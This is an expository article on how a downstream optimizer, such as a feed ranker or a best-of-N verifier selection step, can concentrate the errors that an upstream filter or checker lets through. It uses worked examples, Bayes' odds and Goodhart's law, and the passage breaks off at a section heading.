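# How errors in one AI component are amplified by another that optimizes downstream

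## Generators, filters and rankers, and what it means for an error to be amplified

Many AI products are pipelines in which the output of one model or program becomes the input of the next. In a common arrangement, a generator supplies candidates, such as posts or draft answers, a filter removes some of them, and a ranker scores the rest and shows or keeps those at the top. Mistakes that look rare when engineers test one component alone can still make up much of the final output if a later component selects for high scores and those mistakes score well. For example, a harm classifier might miss one harmful post in ten. If the missed posts are unusually engaging, a ranker that scores posts by engagement will put them at the top of people's feeds.

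The worry is older than today's chatbots. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described how hard machine-learning products are to maintain, and summed up one cause as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Their examples include improvements that do damage. If a downstream model has learned to compensate for an upstream model's badly calibrated scores, silently correcting those scores can cause it to make errors. They argued from engineering experience, not from experiments. The term "compound AI system" dates from 2024. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace it to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research laboratory and reserve it for systems that contain a large language model. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines the term more loosely, as a system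 that handles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components", which also covers a feed with no language model.

### Two everyday pipelines

In a social media feed, the generator is the population of users who post. Most of the rest is a recommender system, which picks the items for a feed and sets their order (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021, *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*). *Feed Ranking and Social Harms* (Shiffman) describes the standard design. The platform gathers an inventory of posts and computes features, such as whether this user has liked this author before. It then runs models that predict various outcomes and combines the predictions into one score per post. Most of the models predict engagement, such as likes, comments and shares. Others may estimate whether the post is harmful.

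X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to serve as a real example. Li and Gao (2026) reconstructed the 2023 version of its ranking system in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. For each timeline request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A light ranker (a logistic regression, which takes little compute) narrowed the pool, and a neural network then predicted how likely the user was to reply to, repost or like each remaining post. The final score was a weighted sum in which a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. X has since replaced the prediction model, and the weights it published in August 2026 lowered the reply weight to 5.0, but the score is still a weighted sum.

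Some systems filter after ranking as well as before it. In the code that X (2026) released in May, early filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from muted accounts, but the check for spam, violence and gore runs after the top-scoring posts are selected. In either order, a harmful post reaches a viewer only if it scores high and passes the check. Rankers can also use signals that a filter might use. X's score includes the predicted chance that the user will report the post, with a negative weight, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* describes platforms where a model's toxicity score may feed into the ranking.

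The other everyday pipeline answers questions. A language model generates many candidate answers to one problem, a verifier checks them, and the system submits one. The verifier filters for correctness and may be a set of software tests, a majority vote among the answers, another language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) separates two questions that a single accuracy figure combines: whether any candidate is correct, and whether the system picks a correct one. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, repeated sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct (a small model from 2024) produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote chose the right answer for only about 43%.

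Systems of this sort choose their final answer in one of two ways. Some pick at random from the answers that the verifier accepted. Others submit the answer with the highest verifier score, which is called best-of-N selection. Only best-of-N selection makes the last step an optimizer, meaning a process that searches for high scores. A feed ranker is also an optimizer, and so is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs score higher.

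### False acceptance and false rejection

A filter makes a false acceptance when it lets a bad item through and a false rejection when it stops a good one. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), which studies imperfect answer checkers, uses these terms. They are less ambiguous than the more common "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on what the filter is meant to detect. Letting a bad item through is a false negative in the literature on content moderation, where classifiers detect harmful posts, but a false positive in the literature on language-model verifiers, where checkers detect correct answers.

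| Filter | "Positive" means | False acceptance is a | False rejection is a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier | harmful | false negative | false positive |
| Answer checker | correct | false positive | false negative |

Most filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so a team can usually reduce false acceptances by making the threshold stricter, but this causes more false rejections. Sculley and colleagues point out that engineers often set thresholds by hand, and that a threshold chosen for one version of a model may be wrong after the model is retrained on new data.

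A second mistake, which distorts the arithmetic more, is to confuse the false acceptance rate (the share of bad items that get through) with the share of accepted items that are bad. The two can differ widely. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the problem is so hard that only one answer in a hundred is correct, about 83% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the checker has not changed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the term "false positive amplification" for a version of this effect, in which an answer that passes after many failed attempts at a problem is more likely to be a false acceptance than one that passes early. In the paper, human experts re-marked answers that a verifier had accepted, and the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts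 the model had needed.

### The amplification factor

What matters to the person at the end of the pipeline is the make-up of the output. The amplification factor of a stage measures how the stage changes it:

amplification factor = (share of bad items after the stage) ÷ (share of bad items before it)

A stage amplifies errors if this factor is above 1 and suppresses them if it is below 1. The checker in the last example suppresses errors on both problems. It cuts the share of wrong answers from 50% to about 5% on the easier problem, a factor of about 0.1, and from 99% to 83% on the hard one, a factor of 0.84. So most of a stage's output can still be wrong even when the stage suppresses errors.

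The factors of successive stages multiply, because the share after one stage is the share before the next. Suppose a filter cuts the share of harmful posts to a fifth of its original value (factor 0.2) and a ranker then raises it tenfold (factor 10). The pipeline's factor is 2, so the share of harmful posts is twice as high in what viewers see as in what users posted. If the ranker's factor were 3, the pipeline's would be 0.6. The platform could then truthfully report that its feed is cleaner than what users posted, even though the ranker had reversed much of the filter's reduction. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, a stage that receives 1% bad items can amplify that share at most a hundredfold.

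The factor is based on proportions rather than counts. A ranker that keeps 50 out of 1,500 posts nearly always reduces the number of harmful posts, but it may well raise their proportion.

The word "amplification" has long been used vaguely in debates about social media. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) says that any measure of it should specify the content, the baseline for comparison, the outcome and the time horizon, and should separate the algorithm's effect from users' behavior. For the outcome, it recommends impressions (the number of times people saw the content) over likes or shares. The usual baseline is a neutral feed, most often posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses a small simulation to show a problem with this baseline. Its 100 simulated accounts are alike, except that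 the ranking gives a few of them an unearned boost for 50 rounds, long enough for them to gain extra followers. Measured afterwards against the chronological feed, a small continuing boost looks like suppression and a very large one barely registers as amplification, because the baseline already includes the followers gained from the earlier boost.

The baseline for the amplification factor is whatever entered the stage. An engineer with access to the system can sample and label that input without deciding what a neutral feed would look like. But some of the problem that the simulation exposes remains. If users have learned that outrage ranks well and post more of it, the ranker receives a worse pool, and the ranker's amplification factor doesn't include its contribution to that decline.

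### Errors passed on, accumulated and amplified

People use "amplified" loosely for almost any error that travels through a pipeline, including cases where nothing searches for a high score.

A later component often passes an error on without amplifying it. For example, a text-recognition program misreads a date in a contract, and a language model copies the wrong date into its summary. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) gives a general condition for this. If every stage multiplies any difference in its input by a factor of at most 1, the total discrepancy at the end is no more than the sum of the discrepancies that arose along the way, so "errors add, and no stage amplifies them". Testing the condition requires running each stage from a controlled input, which published pipelines do not allow.

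Errors also accumulate over steps. If a task takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that the success rate falls to a given level *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. At 95% accuracy per step, success falls below one half at the 14th step. At 99%, it falls below one half at the 69th, so a gain of four percentage points allows tasks about five times as long.

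The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption failed for many of the models they tested. They gave each model a dictionary of words and numbers, told it which word to look up at each turn, and asked it to keep a running sum. Larger models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best openly available model in this test fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the conversation history so that a chosen proportion of the sums were wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, though models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect. For the others, multiplying first-turn accuracies overestimates accuracy on the whole task.

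An error can also grow in size from one component to the next. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measured this in two commercial pipelines by dividing the variation in a component's output by the variation in its input. It calls a connection an amplifier if this ratio exceeds 1 and an absorber if it is below 1. In one pipeline, two connections amplified on average and four absorbed. Even in the two amplifiers, more than half of the comparisons showed a difference shrinking, while a minority showed it growing by more than half, in the most extreme case about sevenfold. One cause was a single changed word in a search query, which made the system retrieve different documents. This kind of amplification needs no optimizer, and it refers to the size of one deviation, whereas the amplification factor tracks how common bad items are. Research on groups of language-model agents uses the term in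 yet another way. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports error amplification of 17.2 for agents working independently, which *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) interprets as the system's failure probability divided by that of a single agent.

Amplification, in the sense of the factor defined above, has a different source, the optimizer, which selects the highest-scoring candidates. If the bad items that survived the filter tend to score higher than the good ones, they make up a larger share of the selection than of the pool. If they score about the same, their share stays the same on average, and if they score lower, it falls. A random draw has none of these effects, so it matters how a question-answering system makes its final pick. In Iyengar's analysis, drawing at random from the accepted answers to a problem gives a correct one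 as often as the accepted answers are correct on average. Taking the top score makes the result depend on how often the very highest-scoring answers are correct, which may be better or worse than the average. A filter by itself can raise the share of bad items only by passing them more readily than good ones, but an optimizer can raise it even when every component performs exactly as it did in its own tests.

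### A running example

Suppose users post 100,000 items in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 are benign. A filter stops 90% of the harmful items and 1% of the benign ones, so its false acceptance rate is 10% and its false rejection rate is 1%. A ranker then scores the remaining items by predicted engagement and puts the few with the highest scores at the top of a feed.

These figures determine how many harmful items reach the ranker, but how many reach a viewer also depends on where the ranker places them.

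## Why picking the highest-scoring items concentrates errors

Suppose a ranker shows every item that scores above some cut-off. The number of harmful items it shows is the number that users posted, times the share that the filter missed, times the chance that a missed item scores above the cut-off. The number of benign items follows in the same way from the share that the filter passed and their own chance of scoring above the cut-off. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of harm, which is the number of harmful items for each benign one:

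odds of harm among shown items = (harmful items posted ÷ benign items posted) × (filter's miss rate ÷ filter's benign pass rate) × (harmful items' chance of scoring above the cut-off ÷ benign items' chance)

This is Bayes' theorem in odds form, and it holds for any distribution of scores. The last ratio, called the selection ratio here, is the ranker's contribution. Both of its probabilities are for items that passed the filter, so if the harmful posts that the filter missed are unusually engaging, estimating the ratio from a sample of all harmful posts will give too low a value.

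### Solving the running example

In the running example, the filter misses 10% of the 1,000 harmful items and passes 99% of the 99,000 benign ones. This leaves 100 harmful and 98,010 benign items, so the harmful share is 0.10%. The ranker's effect on that share depends on the scores. Suppose the benign items' scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful items' scores follow the same curve with its mean shifted to 1. The two groups still overlap a lot, and a random benign item would score higher than a random harmful one about a quarter of the time.

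With the cut-off at 3, a harmful item has a 2.28% chance of appearing and a benign item a 0.135% chance, so the selection ratio is about 17. On average, 2.3 harmful and 132 benign items remain, so 1.7% of what the ranker shows is harmful. That is about 17 times the harmful share among items that passed the filter, and more than the 1% among all the items users posted.

| Cut-off | Harmful items shown | Benign items shown | Harmful share | Ranker's amplification factor |
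|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 49,005 | 0.17% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 15,550 | 0.32% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,230 | 0.71% | 6.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 132 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 3.1 | 4.2% | 41 |

The factor grows with the cut-off because the benign curve falls faster than the harmful one. At a score of *x*, the harmful curve is e^(*x* − 0.5) times as high as the benign one, which is about 12 times at a score of 3 and 33 times at a score of 4. Raising the cut-off discards the items for which this multiple is smallest. Real feeds usually have a fixed number of slots rather than a fixed cut-off, but the effect is the same, because keeping the top 800 items sets the cut-off just below the 800th score. In this example, the feed has a higher harmful share than the original posts had when the ranker shows fewer than about 800 of the 98,110 remaining items.

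The filter still helps. Without it, about 23 harmful and 134 benign items would score above 3, and 14.5% of the feed would be harmful. Because the terms of the formula multiply, the filter divides the odds of harm by 9.9 at every cut-off, whatever the ranker does afterwards. To bring the harmful share above a score of 3 back down to 1%, the filter would have to miss only 5.9% of harmful items instead of 10%.

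The selection ratio is 1 if harmful and benign items have the same score distribution. If harmful items score lower, with a mean of −1, the ratio at a cut-off of 3 is about 0.023, and the ranker removes harm more effectively than the filter did.

The two groups' average scores are not enough to show which case applies. Suppose both groups average 0, but the harmful items' scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At a cut-off of 3 the selection ratio is again about 17, and at 4 it is about 120. A team that compared average engagement would find no difference between harmful and benign posts, and might wrongly conclude that its ranker was neutral.

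### The optimizer's curse

Picking the highest-scoring item also favors items whose scores are too high by chance. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example, reproduced in the wiki entry *Optimizer’s curse*, with three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with a random error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2.0.

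The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, since the best one then tends to score highest. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them, and the pattern still held.

The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the option with the highest estimate may well be the best one, so the curse does not make choosing it a bad decision. But the estimate should not be taken at face value, because the analyst selected it for being high. Gelman agrees with a reader that the winner's curse in auctions has a similar mathematical structure. The firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

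In a pipeline, the optimizer's curse is a case of the odds formula in which a bad item is one whose score is far above its true worth. As long as the errors are unrelated to worth, bad items tend to score higher than the rest, so the selection ratio is above 1 and overrated items make up a larger share of the top of the ranking than of the whole pool.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy shrinks each estimate toward the average, and shrinks noisy estimates more. If true worth and error vary equally, for instance, an item that scores 4 points above average is worth only about 2 points above average, so the remedy halves the score's distance from the average. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinking them makes the forecasts of worth more accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same items are picked for the feed as before. The selection changes only when some scores are noisier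 than others. In the example with unequal spreads, where both groups averaged 0, shrinking would pull the more erratic group's high scores down further and remove much of its advantage at the top, provided the extra spread came from error rather than real differences between items.

### Goodhart's law, with and without an adversary

The curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The law concerns proxies, which are measurable scores that stand in for what someone wants. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it.

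The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will rarely be the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental and write that "it cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* describes it as apparently the easiest kind to beat and advises "just use Bayes". These views are compatible because Bayesian shrinkage removes the excess optimism about the selected items but cannot identify which of them owe their scores to noise.

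In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, the relation between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings no longer track damage. The same risk arises whenever engineers have checked a ranker's scores on ordinary items and then use it to pick exceptional ones.

The causal kind arises when someone acts on the proxy and changes its relation to the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest how this could happen with a model trained to score answers (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Informative answers tend to be good and long. If the scoring model has learned to reward length, selecting for its score will produce longer answers that are no better.

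Only the adversarial kind requires another agent with its own goals. One possibly apocryphal example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

In the running example, no user writes posts to exploit the ranker, and the filter and the ranker both work as designed. The problem arises because engagement has an extra cause, harmfulness, that is not part of what the platform wants. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss metrics with this kind of additional cause and classify the result as a worsened regressional effect.

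How much damage selection does depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, a stricter cut-off still selects better items on average, but the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. The scores then become negatively correlated with the goal beyond some point, so higher-scoring items tend to be worse.

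### Resampling until a verifier accepts

Many question-answering pipelines have no ranker. They draw answers until a verifier accepts one, and submit it. The selection ratio then drops out of the formula, but the first two ratios remain, and they set a maximum accuracy that more computing cannot raise.

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt is right, *c* the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and *f* its false acceptance rate. An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability *pc* and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Otherwise the verifier rejects the answer and the system tries again. On a given problem, a rejection does not change the chances for the next attempt. So whenever the system finally stops, the chance that its answer is right is

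ceiling = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Extra attempts only make it more likely that the system submits something. Iyengar gives the chance of submitting a right answer within *N* attempts as the ceiling times 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. The earlier checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. On the problem that the model gets right once in a hundred tries, the chance of submitting a right answer is 7.7% with ten attempts and 16.0% with fifty, and the ceiling is 16.8%. The ceiling disappears only if *f* is zero, as it is for a program that checks formal proofs.

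Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) introduced this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the few software tests that come with each task as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether the code was actually correct. In one false acceptance, the task was to write a function that picks out the positive numbers in a list. The model's code also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

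For weaker models, a larger share of the accepted programs was wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models could not have matched the accuracy that GPT-4o, then a leading model, reached in a single attempt. All the models in this experiment were checked against the same human-written tests. Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model writes the tests, as is common in practice.

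Iyengar reanalysed these programs and reports that the false acceptance rate *rises* with a model's ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues' result, but both can hold. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues' figure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass. Only about 3% of its accepted answers are then wrong. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, the figure is about 12%. The strong model's figure is lower because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are more plausible.

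### Answers accepted after many attempts

Across a set of problems, answers accepted on later attempts are less trustworthy than those accepted early, because the easy problems drop out first. On any single problem, the attempt number makes no difference. Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this, with figures taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy (solved 87% of the time) and 42% are hard (solved 13% of the time), and the verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The model implies that 16% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third, when almost all the remaining tasks are hard.

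With one attempt per task, the system submits a right answer on 56% of tasks, a wrong one on 11%, and nothing on 33%. With unlimited attempts, it submits a right answer on 72% and a wrong one on 28%. The extra attempts therefore add slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, the best policy in this model is to stop after two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also measured the trade-off directly on four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When a false acceptance was counted as doing four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even ignoring the cost of computing.

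*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) turns the effect into a formula for mathematics problems. If α is the chance that one attempt is right and ε is the verifier's false acceptance rate, and the verifier accepts all right answers, then

chance that an accepted answer is wrong = (1 − α)ε ÷ (α + (1 − α)ε)

This is 1 minus the ceiling derived above. The new step is to estimate α from the number of attempts. If the verifier accepts only one of *N* answers, the observed pass rate is 1/*N*. Correcting for false acceptances gives an estimated α of (1/*N* − ε) ÷ (1 − ε), or zero if that is negative. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, an answer that took two attempts has about a 5% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 16% for four attempts, 37% for eight, and 79% for sixteen. Estimating a probability from a single success is crude, but the paper also proves that the risk keeps rising with *N* under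 a uniform prior on α.

To check the prediction, the researchers had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers per problem, and a program compared each answer with the reference answer. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three mathematicians with PhDs then re-marked 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models re-marked 1,000 from each group. The table gives the share that each judged to be false acceptances.

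| Marker | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large for that. The rates are high partly because answers with the right final result but unsound reasoning counted as false acceptances. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such answers with every model and search method they examined, and drawing more samples did not make them much rarer. They also found that language models, including GPT-4o, were poor at spotting the faulty reasoning. That may explain why the rates in the table are much lower when the two models judged the answers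 than when the mathematicians did.

### Best-of-N selection and how to divide a budget

The selection ratio also matters in best-of-*N* selection. The highest of *N* scores tends to rise with *N*, so drawing more candidates works like raising the cut-off on a feed. Iyengar proves that when scores are binned, accuracy approaches the share of right answers in the top bin as *N* grows. In Iyengar's data, best-of-*N* selection did better than picking among accepted answers on one benchmark and worse on another.

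The data came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a score that combined many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, which consists of competition problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

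Predicting such results is hard because they depend on the rarest scores. When Iyengar forecast best-of-N accuracy for software-repair agents, the forecast was 5 points too high with the measured tails of the score distribution and 7 points too low with normal tails. The 17-fold amplification in the running example also relies on normal tails, so it could be quite different on a real platform even if the average scores matched.

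People often deal with an unreliable verifier by taking a majority vote of several judges. This raises the ceiling on accuracy only if it increases the ratio of true to false acceptances. On GPQA, going from one judge call to nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, accuracy rose by 4.8 points. On MATH-500, the same change raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by only 2.6%, and accuracy hardly moved. A majority vote reinforces errors that most judges share, and a third of all the wrong answers there were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

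Every call to a judge also uses computing that could have produced another candidate. Iyengar's method for dividing the computing budget, SPLIT, first collects a small labelled sample, typically 8 to 64 answers per problem. It uses the sample to estimate how hard the problems are and how often the judge errs, then predicts the accuracy of each possible division and picks the best. On held-out problems, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight in every setting, while each fixed rule tested fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The rule "always use the strongest model" fell about 12 points short on MATH, because at small budgets a single answer from that model needed more computing than the whole budget allowed.

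How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. With only one attempt per task, a software agent resolved 32.5% of tasks when it submitted its work unchecked, but 25.1% when the work needed a verifier score of at least 0.5. The rate fell because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. SPLIT chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more, when there were enough spare candidates to make up for false rejections. These choices depend on the labelled sample resembling the system in use. In a related test, Iyengar drew small samples from the oldest of 175 software agents, and every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer agents' abilities.

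## Which harmful items a filter lets through

Filters tend to miss particular kinds of harmful items, and those kinds may be more engaging than the rest. In the running example, the 100 missed items were only as engaging, on average, as harmful items in general, which is what we would expect if the filter missed items at random.

### Moving the threshold

A harm classifier misses harmful items that score below its threshold. Suppose the harm scores of harmful and benign items in the running example follow normal distributions with equal spread and averages 3.6 standard deviations apart. One threshold then gives the example's 10% miss rate and 1% false rejection rate. The table shows how other thresholds would trade misses against false rejections for the day's 1,000 harmful and 99,000 benign items.

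| Harmful items missed | Benign items stopped | Extra benign items stopped per extra harmful item caught |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 281 (0.28%) | – |
| 100 (10%) | 990 (1%) | 7 |
| 50 (5%) | 2,457 (2.5%) | 29 |
| 10 (1%) | 9,900 (10%) | 186 |

Each extra catch costs more than the last because a lower threshold cuts further into the bulk of the benign items.

Language models used as moderators differ widely in how many harmful items they miss and how many benign ones they flag. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked several models whether to flag each of the same items, about half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Strictness doesn't explain all the differences between models, because Gemma-2-9B missed about as few harmful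 items as Llama but flagged only 27% of the benign ones, so it was better at telling the two groups apart.

Guard models, which developers train specifically to detect unsafe content, can also be lenient. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), another benchmark, they caught an average of 48% of the harmful social media items.

### Kinds of items that filters miss

Some of the items a filter misses barely violate the policy, and people disagree about them too. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, reviewed the classifier's apparent errors and found many of the benchmark labels contestable. Some of the "misses" were personal accounts of accidents or past self-harm, which the benchmark counted as unsafe. Part of a measured miss rate may therefore reflect disagreement about the policy.

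Human reviewers also find policies hard to apply. In a November 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released an email from Facebook containing the full text. Zuckerberg attributed most of the mistakes to the nuances of the rules. One example was the difference between using a racial slur to attack someone and quoting it to condemn it, which depends on context that a classifier may not have. Conversely, a hostile post may contain no telltale words. In one of Hu's examples, OLMo passed a statement that called for a group's exclusion without using a slur.

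Filters also do worse on languages, formats and topics that are rare in their training data. Zuckerberg reported that, of the content Facebook removed, its systems found 96% of the nudity but only 52% of the hate speech before any user reported it. In Myanmar, the figure for hate speech rose from 13% in late 2017 to 63% by the third quarter of 2018, after Facebook invested in technology and reviewers there. These percentages leave out harmful content that nobody found, so the true miss rates could be much higher than these figures imply. *Poly-Guard* avoids this problem because its items have labels. On its Instagram items, the guard models' average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Hu also found that several guard models missed more harmful items outside the categories their documentation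 covers.

Authors adapt as well. *The Politics Attention Makes* (Törnberg, 2026) cites interview and field studies of creators who infer a platform's rules from their own metrics and adjust by trial, error and imitation. Removals provide the same kind of feedback. If authors give up the kinds of posts a filter catches and keep producing the kinds it misses, its miss rate will rise even though the filter hasn't changed. Authors can also select for engagement before the ranker does. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 finding at Facebook that many popular pages for American identity groups were run by administrators outside the US, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement.

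### Engagement near the policy line

Zuckerberg's note also claimed that wherever Facebook draws the line for what it allows, posts near the line get more engagement on average, even from users who later report disliking them. The claim concerns permitted posts, but if the pattern holds, posts just beyond the current line should be at least as engaging as those just short of it, because they would be the permitted posts near the line if Facebook had drawn it further out. A filter is also likely to miss these posts.

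The published evidence for the claim was thin. Zuckerberg attributed it to "our research" and gave two examples (photos that are revealing but not nude, and posts that are offensive but not hate speech), but no figures or methods. At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Representative Debbie Dingell asked him whether the claim was still accurate. MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem* (2021) recounts that Dingell cited a former Facebook researcher who had spoken of "study after study" inside the company. Those studies were unpublished.

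Cunningham and colleagues provide some support from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Many participants had found that higher-quality items had lower predicted engagement, though not everywhere. In one internal Facebook analysis, users surveyed about posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, were more likely than average to call them "bad for the world".

Cunningham and colleagues warn that such correlations can mislead when they come only from items a feed has shown. If a ranker rewards both quality and engagement, a low-quality item appears only when its predicted engagement is high enough to compensate. Low quality will then correlate with high engagement among the items shown, even if the two are unrelated in the full pool.

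YouTube disputes that borderline content is more engaging on average. In a post about its recommendation system, the company says it hasn't seen evidence for this and notes that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views than other videos on average. But YouTube demotes borderline videos, which lowers their views. Its other evidence is stronger: after it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Cunningham and colleagues add that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks and recovered later. Sensational videos may therefore attract viewers at first and put them off over time. A ranker that predicts immediate reactions would detect only the initial attraction.

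The best causal evidence comes from a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025). They used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. However, the experiment tested the effect of toxicity, not of how close content comes to breaking a platform's rules.

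Törnberg's study comes closer to testing the curve Zuckerberg described. It used models trained to predict engagement from a post's text, after adjusting for audience size and timing. On X and Bluesky, predicted engagement rose with toxicity up to a moderate level and then fell, so the most abusive posts did not get the highest predicted engagement. Insults and attacks on people's identity were associated with more shares on X, while personal and positive posts were associated with more likes across platforms. These correlations don't separate the ranking algorithm's effect from the audience's taste.

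In other studies, hostile content did not consistently draw more engagement. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) found that in government-run influence campaigns, Russia's toxic posts averaged 86 engagements and its other posts 28, but non-toxic posts drew more engagement in campaigns from Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Catalonia. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) compared posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes with other political posts. Users liked 4.6% of the hostile posts they viewed and 5.2% of the other political posts, and reshared both at nearly the same rate. The hostile posts drew more engagement than the average non-hostile post, probably because political posts in general did.

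Zuckerberg's claim is therefore plausible for some kinds of content on some platforms, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule. To know whether it applies, a platform would have to measure engagement with the harmful items its own filter misses.

### The running example with more engaging misses

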